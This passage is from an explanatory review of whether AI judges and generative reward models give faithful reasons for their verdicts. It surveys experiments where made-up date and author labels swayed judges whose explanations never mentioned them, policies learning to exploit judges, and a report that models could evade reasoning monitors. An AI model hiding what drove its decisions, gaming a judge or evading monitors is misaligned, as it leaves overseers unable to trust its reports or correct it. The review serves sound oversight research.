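of the time with explanations, and $0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$ of the time with passages. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.70$. ChatGPT was slightly above that point, so the averages look similar. If it had been right only half the time, people would have scored about 61% with explanations and 67% with passages, assuming they trusted it just as much.

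This is a serious concern for anyone who wants to oversee policy training by reading a judge's rationales. As the policy learns to exploit the judge, a larger share of the verdicts people read will be wrong. Rationales that helped at the start of training could become harmful later while looking just as convincing.

No group in the experiment saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the results can't show whether some people followed the verdict and ignored the text. The clinical study did include advice without an explanation, and the text had a smaller effect there.

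Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages. Combining the passages with an explanation was no better than showing the passages alone, so the benefit clinicians got from combining text and maps may not extend to combining two kinds of text.

### Which concepts suit words

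A picture can be more precise than a sentence for concepts with a location, such as a shadow on a lung or the score display in Seaquest. It is also easier to check, because a viewer can see whether the highlighted region contains what it should. Words are better for describing rules and absences. For example, "gives a reward when no goal block is visible" is hard to draw, even though it describes a very simple game.

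Honesty and fairness have no location, so Leike and colleagues were probably right that language is easier to understand for these concepts. None of these studies tested whether it would also be more accurate for them. The results for neurons are not encouraging, since descriptions often failed even for concepts as clear as days of the week. Inaccurate descriptions are also harder to notice when they use abstract words. A reader can quickly find a Thursday that fails to activate a neuron, but if a dishonest answer scores well, they might dismiss it as a borderline case.

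An alternative to both words and pictures is to learn the reward function as a decision tree, which people can read directly but which may perform worse (*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, 2024). The simplest alternative is to show people examples. Ordinary photographs beat feature visualisations in one experiment and matched them in the other, so outperforming visual techniques would be only weak evidence that a description of a reward model is useful. It would be stronger evidence if the description helped people predict scores better than a handful of high- and low-scoring answers did.

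## Tests of whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers can find out whether a judge's stated reasons are its real ones only by intervening. They change something that should not affect the verdict and, if the verdict changes, check whether the judge's reasons mention what they changed.

The method comes from work on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models subtly biased questions. Models biased towards a wrong answer wrote detailed reasoning supporting it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026).

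### False labels on unchanged answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this kind of test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and attached a false label to each text. For example, they dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. Other labels described the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity, or attributed the text to an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and asked for a new verdict.

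The first measure is the verdict shift. The paper defines it as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables report a slightly different quantity:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is "new"}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is "old"})$$

The second measure is the acknowledgment rate, the share of the judge's explanations that mention the label.

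*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, gives the raw figures for one case. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, a shift of 30 points. None of the 200 explanations mentioned the date, so the acknowledgment rate was 0%. The judges in this study instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

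At least 30 of GPT-4o's verdicts must have changed, but there could have been more. For example, 35 changes in favour of the newer label and 5 in favour of the older one would also give a net shift of 30. With 100 pairs, a shift of this size has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The table shows the results of the 2026 study on creative writing, with shifts in percentage points. A positive shift is towards the newer text or the educated author.

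| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on a made-up date, but its reasons never mentioned one. On factual questions, Llama 3 70B's choices shifted by 37 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. On the same questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date evidently did not stop it from influencing them.

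A mention also doesn't prove that the label influenced the verdict. On factual questions, 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen's mentioned the author's ethnicity, but their choices shifted by only 0 and −3 points. The acknowledgment rate also covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that did not change, so Gemma could have mentioned the date mostly in cases where it made no difference. The rate among changed verdicts would be more informative, except for judges that never mentioned the label, whose rate is zero either way.

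Gender labels shifted the judges' verdicts only slightly, by between −6 and 4 points, and the judges never mentioned the labels in their stated reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender. That may be right, but verdict changes in opposite directions would cancel out in their measure.

The two studies should not count as independent replications. GPT-4o's date shifts are the same in both, 30 points on factual answers and 16 on creative writing, and the researchers used the same prompt and settings that remove most randomness. In the earlier study, neither judge, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned any label.

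### What an unmentioned label shows

In both studies, the prompt asked the judge for the number of its chosen answer first and its reason second. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot have caused it. The reason can still be accurate, because the labels are in the judge's context when it writes the reason. The tests show that the stated reasons left out an important influence. They do not show whether the same would happen with a generative reward model that writes its critique first. All six judges in the larger study date from 2024 or 2025.

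Some of the labels were also arguably relevant. A judge that is unsure about a scientific question could sensibly prefer an answer from 2025 to one from 1950, or an expert's answer to a stranger's, and nobody told the judges that the labels were false. This defence is weaker for creative writing, where Claude 3 Haiku had its 71-point shift. Even if using the date was reasonable, the judge's explanation should have mentioned it.

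A harder objection is that a judge can omit a factor that changed its verdict and still give a true reason. Suppose it finds two stories almost equally good and slightly prefers the first for its dialogue, but would have chosen the second if not for the date. If it writes that the first has better dialogue, the reason is incomplete but not false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests which count such omissions as unfaithful confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a short text can never list everything that affected a large network's output.

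To support this, the researchers gave general language models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They looked only at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In at least 80% of these, the smaller models' reasoning did not mention the hint. But a mention often appeared when the researchers sampled the reasoning repeatedly. Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 samples. The researchers see this as a sign that the model could report the hint but had left it out. Extra samples made little difference with the smaller models when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

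This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. If each sample mentioned the professor 13% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

An overseer usually reads one explanation per verdict, and 87% of those would omit the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make every stated reason false. But the omitted reason can be the most important one for overseeing a reward model. A developer who read GPT-4o's explanations would learn that clarity and completeness help an answer, but not that adding "written in 2025" also helps. A policy trained against GPT-4o's judgements could learn to add that phrase to its answers.

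### Demanding evidence before a preference

If judges rationalise verdicts they have already reached, making them collect evidence first might help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five older open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a dataset of 1,000 summaries. Most of their experiments compared two paraphrased summaries by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively, so a good judge should rarely prefer either summary.

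Their framework separates the texts $X$ from cues $C$ that carry no evidence about quality, such as a label naming the kind of system that wrote a summary. A judge is cue-invariant if changing $C$ alone affects neither its ranking $r$ nor measurable properties $\phi$ of its explanation $e$:

$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

The judges first compared the summaries without labels. They then saw labels, presented as correct, that credited summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program. In other conditions, they saw these labels swapped, saw meaningless badges instead, or saw the swapped labels first and the correction after giving their verdict.

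Tapwal and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. The baseline asks for a verdict with a brief explanation. The second tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes passages to support them, without giving a preference. It may not edit these notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the totals determine the verdict.

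The table gives ranges across the five judges. The second column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how much verdicts for summary 1 increased when the "correct" labels appeared. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and measured how often the explanations echoed that cue, for instance by praising the padding as detail.

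| Instructions | Ties without labels | Shift to summary 1 | Verdicts changed after correction | Explanations echoing the padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 29–49 points | 76–85% | 30–55% |
| Four criteria | 71–84% | 55–71 points | 76–82% | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 82–94% | at most 1 point | 5–22% | 15–26% |

Writing the evidence first seems to have made a large difference, while naming the criteria made judges more vulnerable to the labels and the padding than they were at baseline. A confident tone had similar effects, and Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive style earns extra credit under criteria such as fluency. Zhou's mathematics judges also improved greatly when they had to commit to their own solution before using the proposed one, so the order of a judge's steps may matter more generally.

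However, a judge that always answered "tie" would also be unaffected by labels. The evidence-first judges tied on nearly all the unlabelled pairs, which was correct for these summaries, but the experiment does not show how well they would pick the better summary when one exists. Gemma's few remaining preferences split 34 to 29 without labels and 39 to 36 with them. The labels did not noticeably sway these preferences, which suggests that abstaining does not fully explain the result.

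The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. If the baseline judges had been following the label that names a language model, swapping the labels should have moved their preference to summary 2. Instead, they still preferred summary 1 in 75–100% of cases, compared with 46–55% without labels, so the labels changed the verdicts, but apparently not because of what they meant. The paper describes this as a corrective movement away from the false label in one place and as strong anchoring in another. The high rate of changed verdicts after correction is also ambiguous. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts when the labels were corrected. They may have taken the correction as a request to change their verdicts.

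The measurements of the explanations are less convincing than those of the verdicts. When swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations reportedly differed from the unlabelled ones by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. Under the paper's formula, those scores imply a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6 between the two explanations' vectors, which would be very strange for two comments on the same summaries. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

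Cue invariance is also different from faithfulness. Tapwal and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge that wrote "I chose this one because an expert wrote it" would not be cue-invariant, but its explanation could be faithful. A judge that always wrote "I considered both texts carefully" could pass the test on explanations while revealing nothing about how it decided. The protocol therefore has better support as a way to keep labels from affecting verdicts than as a way to make the stated reasons true.

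The order of steps is not completely clear. The paper describes the evidence, scoring and verdict as separate turns, but prints them as one prompt whose output format puts the verdict before the explanation. The labels also stay visible while the judge writes its notes, so the judge could look harder for flaws in the summary it expects to be worse, and the notes would preserve that bias.

### Do newer judges behave differently?

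*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested the part of the question about verdicts on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge wrote a short explanation before giving its verdict, and two also had to reason privately before answering.

The researchers accounted for random changes of mind by sending each original prompt twice. Their measure of bias for most cues is

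$$E = P(\text{verdict changes with the cue}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a repeat})$$

If a cue changes 15% of verdicts and simply asking again changes 5%, the cue gets credit for 10 points.

Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. But emotional tone and citations influenced the 2026 judges at least as much as the earlier ones. On pairs where both answers were correct but one was clearer, these cues lowered the 2026 judges' accuracy by 12 to 17 points on average. Irrelevant features still influenced these judges even though they explained before deciding.

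Some of these reactions could be justified. The added citations were invented, so a judge that marked an answer down for one may have detected that it looked fake. Rewriting an answer in an angry or cheerful tone may also have made it less clear.

One comparison offers weak evidence that writing an explanation may help a judge resist some cues. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance. Two models built on it that return probabilities without a written explanation changed 26% and 27%. But these models had also been fine-tuned to make decisions, and Lukassen and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of omitting the explanation.

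They did not check whether the explanations mentioned the cues, and no published study seems to have done so for judges of this generation. Evidence from general models is mixed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites earlier work by Chua and Evans, in which reasoning models mentioned the influence of artificial cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Its own experiments tested more natural influences, such as demographic details and the content of a text, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in a reasoning model and a standard one. The paper suggests that an explicit cue is easier for a model to recognise and name than a bias it has learned.

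Labels giving an answer's date or author are obvious additions, whereas length and tone are part of the answer itself. A judge in a reward model could learn to report reliably that a label saying "written by an expert" affected its score, yet never report that it scores long answers higher. Tests that use only labels would then overestimate how faithful its explanations are.

### Changing the reasoning instead of the input

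Another type of test changes the model's written reasoning but not the question. If the model bases its answer on that reasoning, deleting or altering it should sometimes change the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava took model reasoning that didn't mention a hint and replaced all of it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% with one of the larger models. So the reasoning sometimes affected the answer even though it omitted the hint, but in most settings more than half of the answers stayed the same without it.

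They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the question without the hint, followed by reasoning that was written with the hint present. If this raises the probability of the hinted answer, the reasoning carries some of the hint's influence. Reasoning written with the professor hint raised that probability for all three smaller models on all three datasets, even though it never mentioned the professor.

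Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that such reasoning is not purely an after-the-fact justification. That conclusion is fair, but it should not reassure an overseer much, because the hint shaped the argument that helped produce the answer, and a reader saw only the argument.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted faulty reasoning instead of deleting the model's original reasoning. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong conclusion. They inserted this argument at the start of a model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the planted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

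A model passes if three conditions hold:

$$\text{faithful} = \chi(o) \wedge \chi(o') \wedge \kappa(o, o')$$

Here $o$ is the original output and $o'$ is the output after the insertion. $\chi$ requires the output to explain any switch in position between its reasoning and its answer. $\kappa$ requires the insertion to change the position in the later reasoning or the answer.

Suppose a model recommends accepting a scientific paper, and the planted argument is that the paper lacks a necessary comparison. The model passes if it continues the criticism and recommends rejection. It fails if it continues the criticism but recommends acceptance without explanation, because its answer does not follow from its stated reasoning. By this definition, it also fails if it openly points out that the comparison is on page 6 and returns to its original recommendation, because the recommendation has not changed.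 That seems too harsh, because a judge should correct mistakes openly.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the scored outputs failed, most commonly because the model changed its position after the insertion without explanation. On legal questions 70% of outputs passed, compared with only 24% in coding and 28% in mathematics, where the researchers think models often corrected the planted mistake silently. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31. If the same holds for judges, a high benchmark score is little evidence that their verdicts follow from their reasons.

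RFEval tests general models, but one of its tasks, deciding whether a paper is acceptable, is close to judging. The models passed 58% of the time on this task, although more than half of the cases were excluded, mostly because the model already agreed with the planted argument. The model gpt-oss-120b, which was the gold-standard judge in the policy-training experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, passed 71% of the time on paper reviews but only 27.5% overall. Results from mathematics may therefore not predict how such a model behaves when it judges.

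A developer could run the same test on a generative reward model by replacing a critique that favours answer A with one that favours B and measuring the change in $P(A \mid x, c)$, the probability of choosing A given the answers $x$ and the critique $c$. The developer must be able to insert the new critique as the model's own output. Han and colleagues report that many providers of closed models prevent this, and that models often treated reasoning supplied in an ordinary message as the user's words. Developers who train their own reward models do not have this problem.

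Editing the critique tests whether the verdict depends on it, while changing the labels tests whether the critique reports what influenced the verdict. A judge can pass the first test and fail the second. To detect this, a developer could collect critiques written with false date labels, remove the labels, and show the judge the same answers with those critiques. If the judge still favoured the answer that had been labelled as newer, the date would be influencing the verdict through critiques that never mentioned it.

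## How training creates or reduces rationalisation

Judges leave out what influenced their verdicts partly because the usual training scores only whether the verdict matches a human label, not the text before it. Developers can also reward a judge for giving the reasons people gave. In one large experiment this made judges more accurate, but the experiment did not show that their reasons were faithful. An attempt to reward faithfulness directly failed. However, models learned to report their own preferences more accurately when researchers had installed those preferences and so knew the right answer.

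### What a verdict-only reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a judge typically writes several critiques of the same two answers and earns 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe such outcome rewards as zero at every step except the last. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each critique's reward $R_i$ with those of the other critiques in its group:

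$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes critiques with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, each of the six gets about +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. A critique that checked both dates in the Suez example gets the same +0.58 as one that just called the longer answer "more insightful". If all eight verdicts are right, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, and the rewards have no effect on the text.

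The reward can even favour rationalisation over honest checking. Suppose people chose the more accurate answer in 70% of the training comparisons and the longer one in 80%. A judge that checks accuracy and decides on that basis will earn an average reward of 0.7. A judge that picks the longer answer will earn 0.8, whether it writes about accuracy or says it chose by length. The judge probably starts out much more likely to write about accuracy, because that is how people write reviews, and the reward doesn't change this.

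### Matching a judge's reasons with people's

One remedy is to check the reasons as well as the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used comparisons from HelpSteer3 in which annotators explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, keeping concrete ones and dropping general impressions. The researchers checked 93 of these lists by hand and kept comparisons with three to seven points.

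The judge also lists its reasons, most important first, before it gives a verdict. Another language model compares the two lists and gives each pairing of a human reason $i$ with a judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. A reason too vague to point to anything in the answers scores 0. The total for one comparison comes from the best way of pairing up the reasons:

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

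Here $\pi$ is a set of pairs in which no reason appears twice. Without this rule, a broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" could match three human reasons at once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers over $N$ comparisons, where $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

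In one comparison, a user wanted adverts for something called Tips, with a "count limit 100" and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The human annotator preferred answer B and gave four reasons. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B, but only o3 gave reasons similar to the annotator's.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
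| A uses hashtags, which don't suit adverts | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3 scored 3 out of 4 and o3-mini scored 0. o3-mini credited B for a heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters, without checking their length. It also praised B's emoji and clearly labelled options. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to claim that its answers meet the user's requirements, whether or not they do.

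The human list can be disputed, though, because the user never said what the limit of 100 applied to. Three of A's four adverts exceed 100 characters, but all four together contain only about 65 words. A judge that applied a 100-word limit would lose credit for a defensible reading.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The measure seems stable. Scores were nearly identical whichever of two models did the matching ($R^2 = 0.983$), and the judges' ranking was similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

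### What training did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with two different rewards. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a judge earned nothing for good reasons with the wrong verdict. The score for the reasons was average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

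$\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If a judge's first three reasons match three of four human reasons, it scores 0.75. If two unmatched reasons come before them, the score drops to about 0.36. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list do not lower the score, so in principle a judge could gain by adding many extra reasons in case some match.

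The table shows what each reward did. The benchmark and policy scores come from judges built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |
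| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Creative-writing score of a policy trained with the judge | – | 62.0% | 69.1% |

Both judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts throughout training, so that reward did not show that one judge's reasons were getting worse. The judge rewarded only for its verdicts increasingly wrote that an answer was "more detailed" or that some code had "a logical error", without saying where. Wang and colleagues think this judge often picked a winner first and then praised it. That would fit the results, but they inferred it from the wording. Removing the praise and checking whether the verdict changed would test this better.

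Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict clearly helped on data like the training data. On creative writing, it mainly prevented the decline in consistency that came with rewarding only the verdict. Consistency there ended up only 0.014 above its starting point, which could be chance with 207 comparisons.

The improvement on JudgeBench is more impressive, because its questions have right answers and the judge had not trained on them. Most of the gain came from knowledge questions, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 73.4%, and code questions, where it rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Accuracy on mathematics did not change. On RM-Bench's chat questions, where writing reasons had not helped NVIDIA's judges, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 74.9%.

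Why the judges improved is less clear. Both started from the same model and were trained the same way, but one also received information from the human explanations. As with Liu, Yu and colleagues' reasoning judges, the richer training data may account for some of the gain. The judge could have learned from the explanations what to look for, even if its stated reasons did not determine its verdicts.

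The policy results also need some caution. Training with either judge raised the model's creative writing score well above its initial 41%, and the 7-point difference between the two results is well outside the confidence intervals. On harder general prompts the difference was only 2 points, and the intervals overlap. A language model grades this benchmark, and policies can learn to write answers that fool judges other than the one that trained them.

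Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the judge's reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. This shows that a generative reward model's reasons and verdict can be only loosely connected. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict makes the judge produce good reasons and a correct verdict, but the result would be the same if separate processes produced them. Neither reward measures whether different reasons would have led to a different verdict.

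### Why agreement with people is not faithfulness

The Suez judge chose the longer answer for its length but wrote that the date was correct. If the annotator also mentioned the date, the judge's rationalisation would match the annotator's reason, while a faithful "I chose it because it is longer" would score 0. Rationale consistency therefore measures something close to plausibility, and training for it could teach a judge to rationalise more like a person.

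The reasons humans give may also be rationalisations. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they described differences in quality that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

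Wu repeated this with the kind of task that produces training data for reward models. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant defended this answer as "specific and accurate". Other explanations described the answer the person had originally chosen, so not every participant was inventing reasons for the answer on the page.

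The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, so a convincing reason is poor evidence of what caused a choice. It is not direct evidence that annotators' usual explanations are false. The participants could no longer see both answers, and many probably had weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. In other settings, some studies have found that people can report fairly accurately how much weight they give to different attributes.

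Language models can also defend verdicts they did not give. Wu told fifteen language-model judges, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. When the judges could still see their original reasoning, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When they could see only their original verdict, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept them, but six still objected almost every time.

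Wang and colleagues reasonably defend their measure on the grounds that it exposes shortcuts that accuracy misses. o3-mini's reasons suggested that it had not checked the length of the adverts, which could not be seen from its verdict alone. A specific reason is also harder to produce without examining the answers. A judge can call any answer "clearer", but to write that A never names the product, it has to find that out at some point. Even so, the judge may have found the flaw and decided on other grounds. One could test this by adding the product's name to A and asking for a new verdict.

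A low score therefore seems more informative than a high one. A judge that repeatedly misses the concrete flaws people find probably bases its correct verdicts on something else. If it does find them, a developer still has to test whether they affect the verdict.

Wang and colleagues call the failure "deceptive alignment", by which they mean that a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that has its own goals and behaves well during training so that training will not change those goals. Nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was doing this.

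### Reasons written backwards from the answer

Developers who lack human explanations often give a language model the correct verdict and ask it to write the reasons. In experiments by Mahan and colleagues, judges trained on such reasons got worse on unfamiliar questions as training continued. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, although it studied general language models rather than judges. The model that writes the reasons knows the answer and can work towards it, but a model trained on them has to reason without knowing the answer.

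They measure how much the answer guides the writing by comparing the writer's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R_{<t}$ the reasoning so far, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If seeing the answer makes the next word much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the reasoning at that point. A simpler measure is the number of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning.

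Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the paper's scale, but raised the answer's influence on the writing from 47.5 to 52.5. A more threatening instruction had much the same effect. Peng and colleagues compare this to asking someone not to think of a white bear, since the writer has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They did not test this explanation directly. Even if it is wrong, deleting critiques that openly refer to a known verdict would not remove the verdict's influence on the remaining critiques.

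A better method was to have the writer first produce an outline with steps such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", describing each step without its result. For example, a step could be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The writer then expanded the outline into full reasoning. This lowered the word overlap to 30.3 and the answer's influence to 33.3, even though the writer could see the answer at both stages.

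Training on ordinary backward reasoning greatly reduced performance outside the subjects it covered. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 70.0% of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before this training and 33.3% afterwards. With a refined version of the outline method, it solved 44.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop largely to backward reasoning, but they say the training data contained little comparable mathematics, which could account for much of it. Backward reasoning did much less harm in a smaller test on general requests, where models trained on it scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for models trained on reasoning written without the answer.

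### Reinforcement learning on general reasoning models

Rewarding only final answers may also make answers depend less on reasoning in models that are not judges. Han and colleagues took two 7-billion-parameter models and compared versions of each that differed mainly in their later training. The table shows the percentage of cases each version passed in RFEval, the test that plants faulty reasoning in a model's thinking.

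| Later training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Imitation of example answers | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues suggest that imitation trains the model on the whole text, including how the reasoning leads to the answer, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only the format and the final answer. In a related check on four other models, a published reward for step-by-step reasoning was slightly higher on average when an output's reasoning and answer did not fit together (0.67) than when they did (0.63).

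But reinforcement learning without the imitation stage barely changed MiMo's score, so reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less faithful. Fewer cases qualified for the test with that version, so the comparison is less certain. Some of the drop could also come from models silently correcting the planted mistake more often, which RFEval counts as a failure.

OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is whether a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It is related to faithfulness but not the same, because reasoning can omit a minor influence and still reveal a plan to break the rules.

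In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It says the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the decrease. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without generating more text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. A judge built on such a model could do more of its computation in vectors, and its written reasons might account for less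 of the verdict.

### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

If neither correct verdicts nor human-like reasons guarantee faithfulness, a developer could try to reward it directly. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, did this for an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Like a judge's verdict, this is a choice between two options, which the model makes after writing its reasoning. The reward was

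$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3 \cdot \text{dep})$$

where $\text{dep}$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway would have changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision thus earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning and 1 if it did not.

The reward did not make the model's decisions depend more on its reasoning, and the decisions were about as good as those of a model rewarded only for accuracy. The differences were smaller than those between repeated runs with the same reward.

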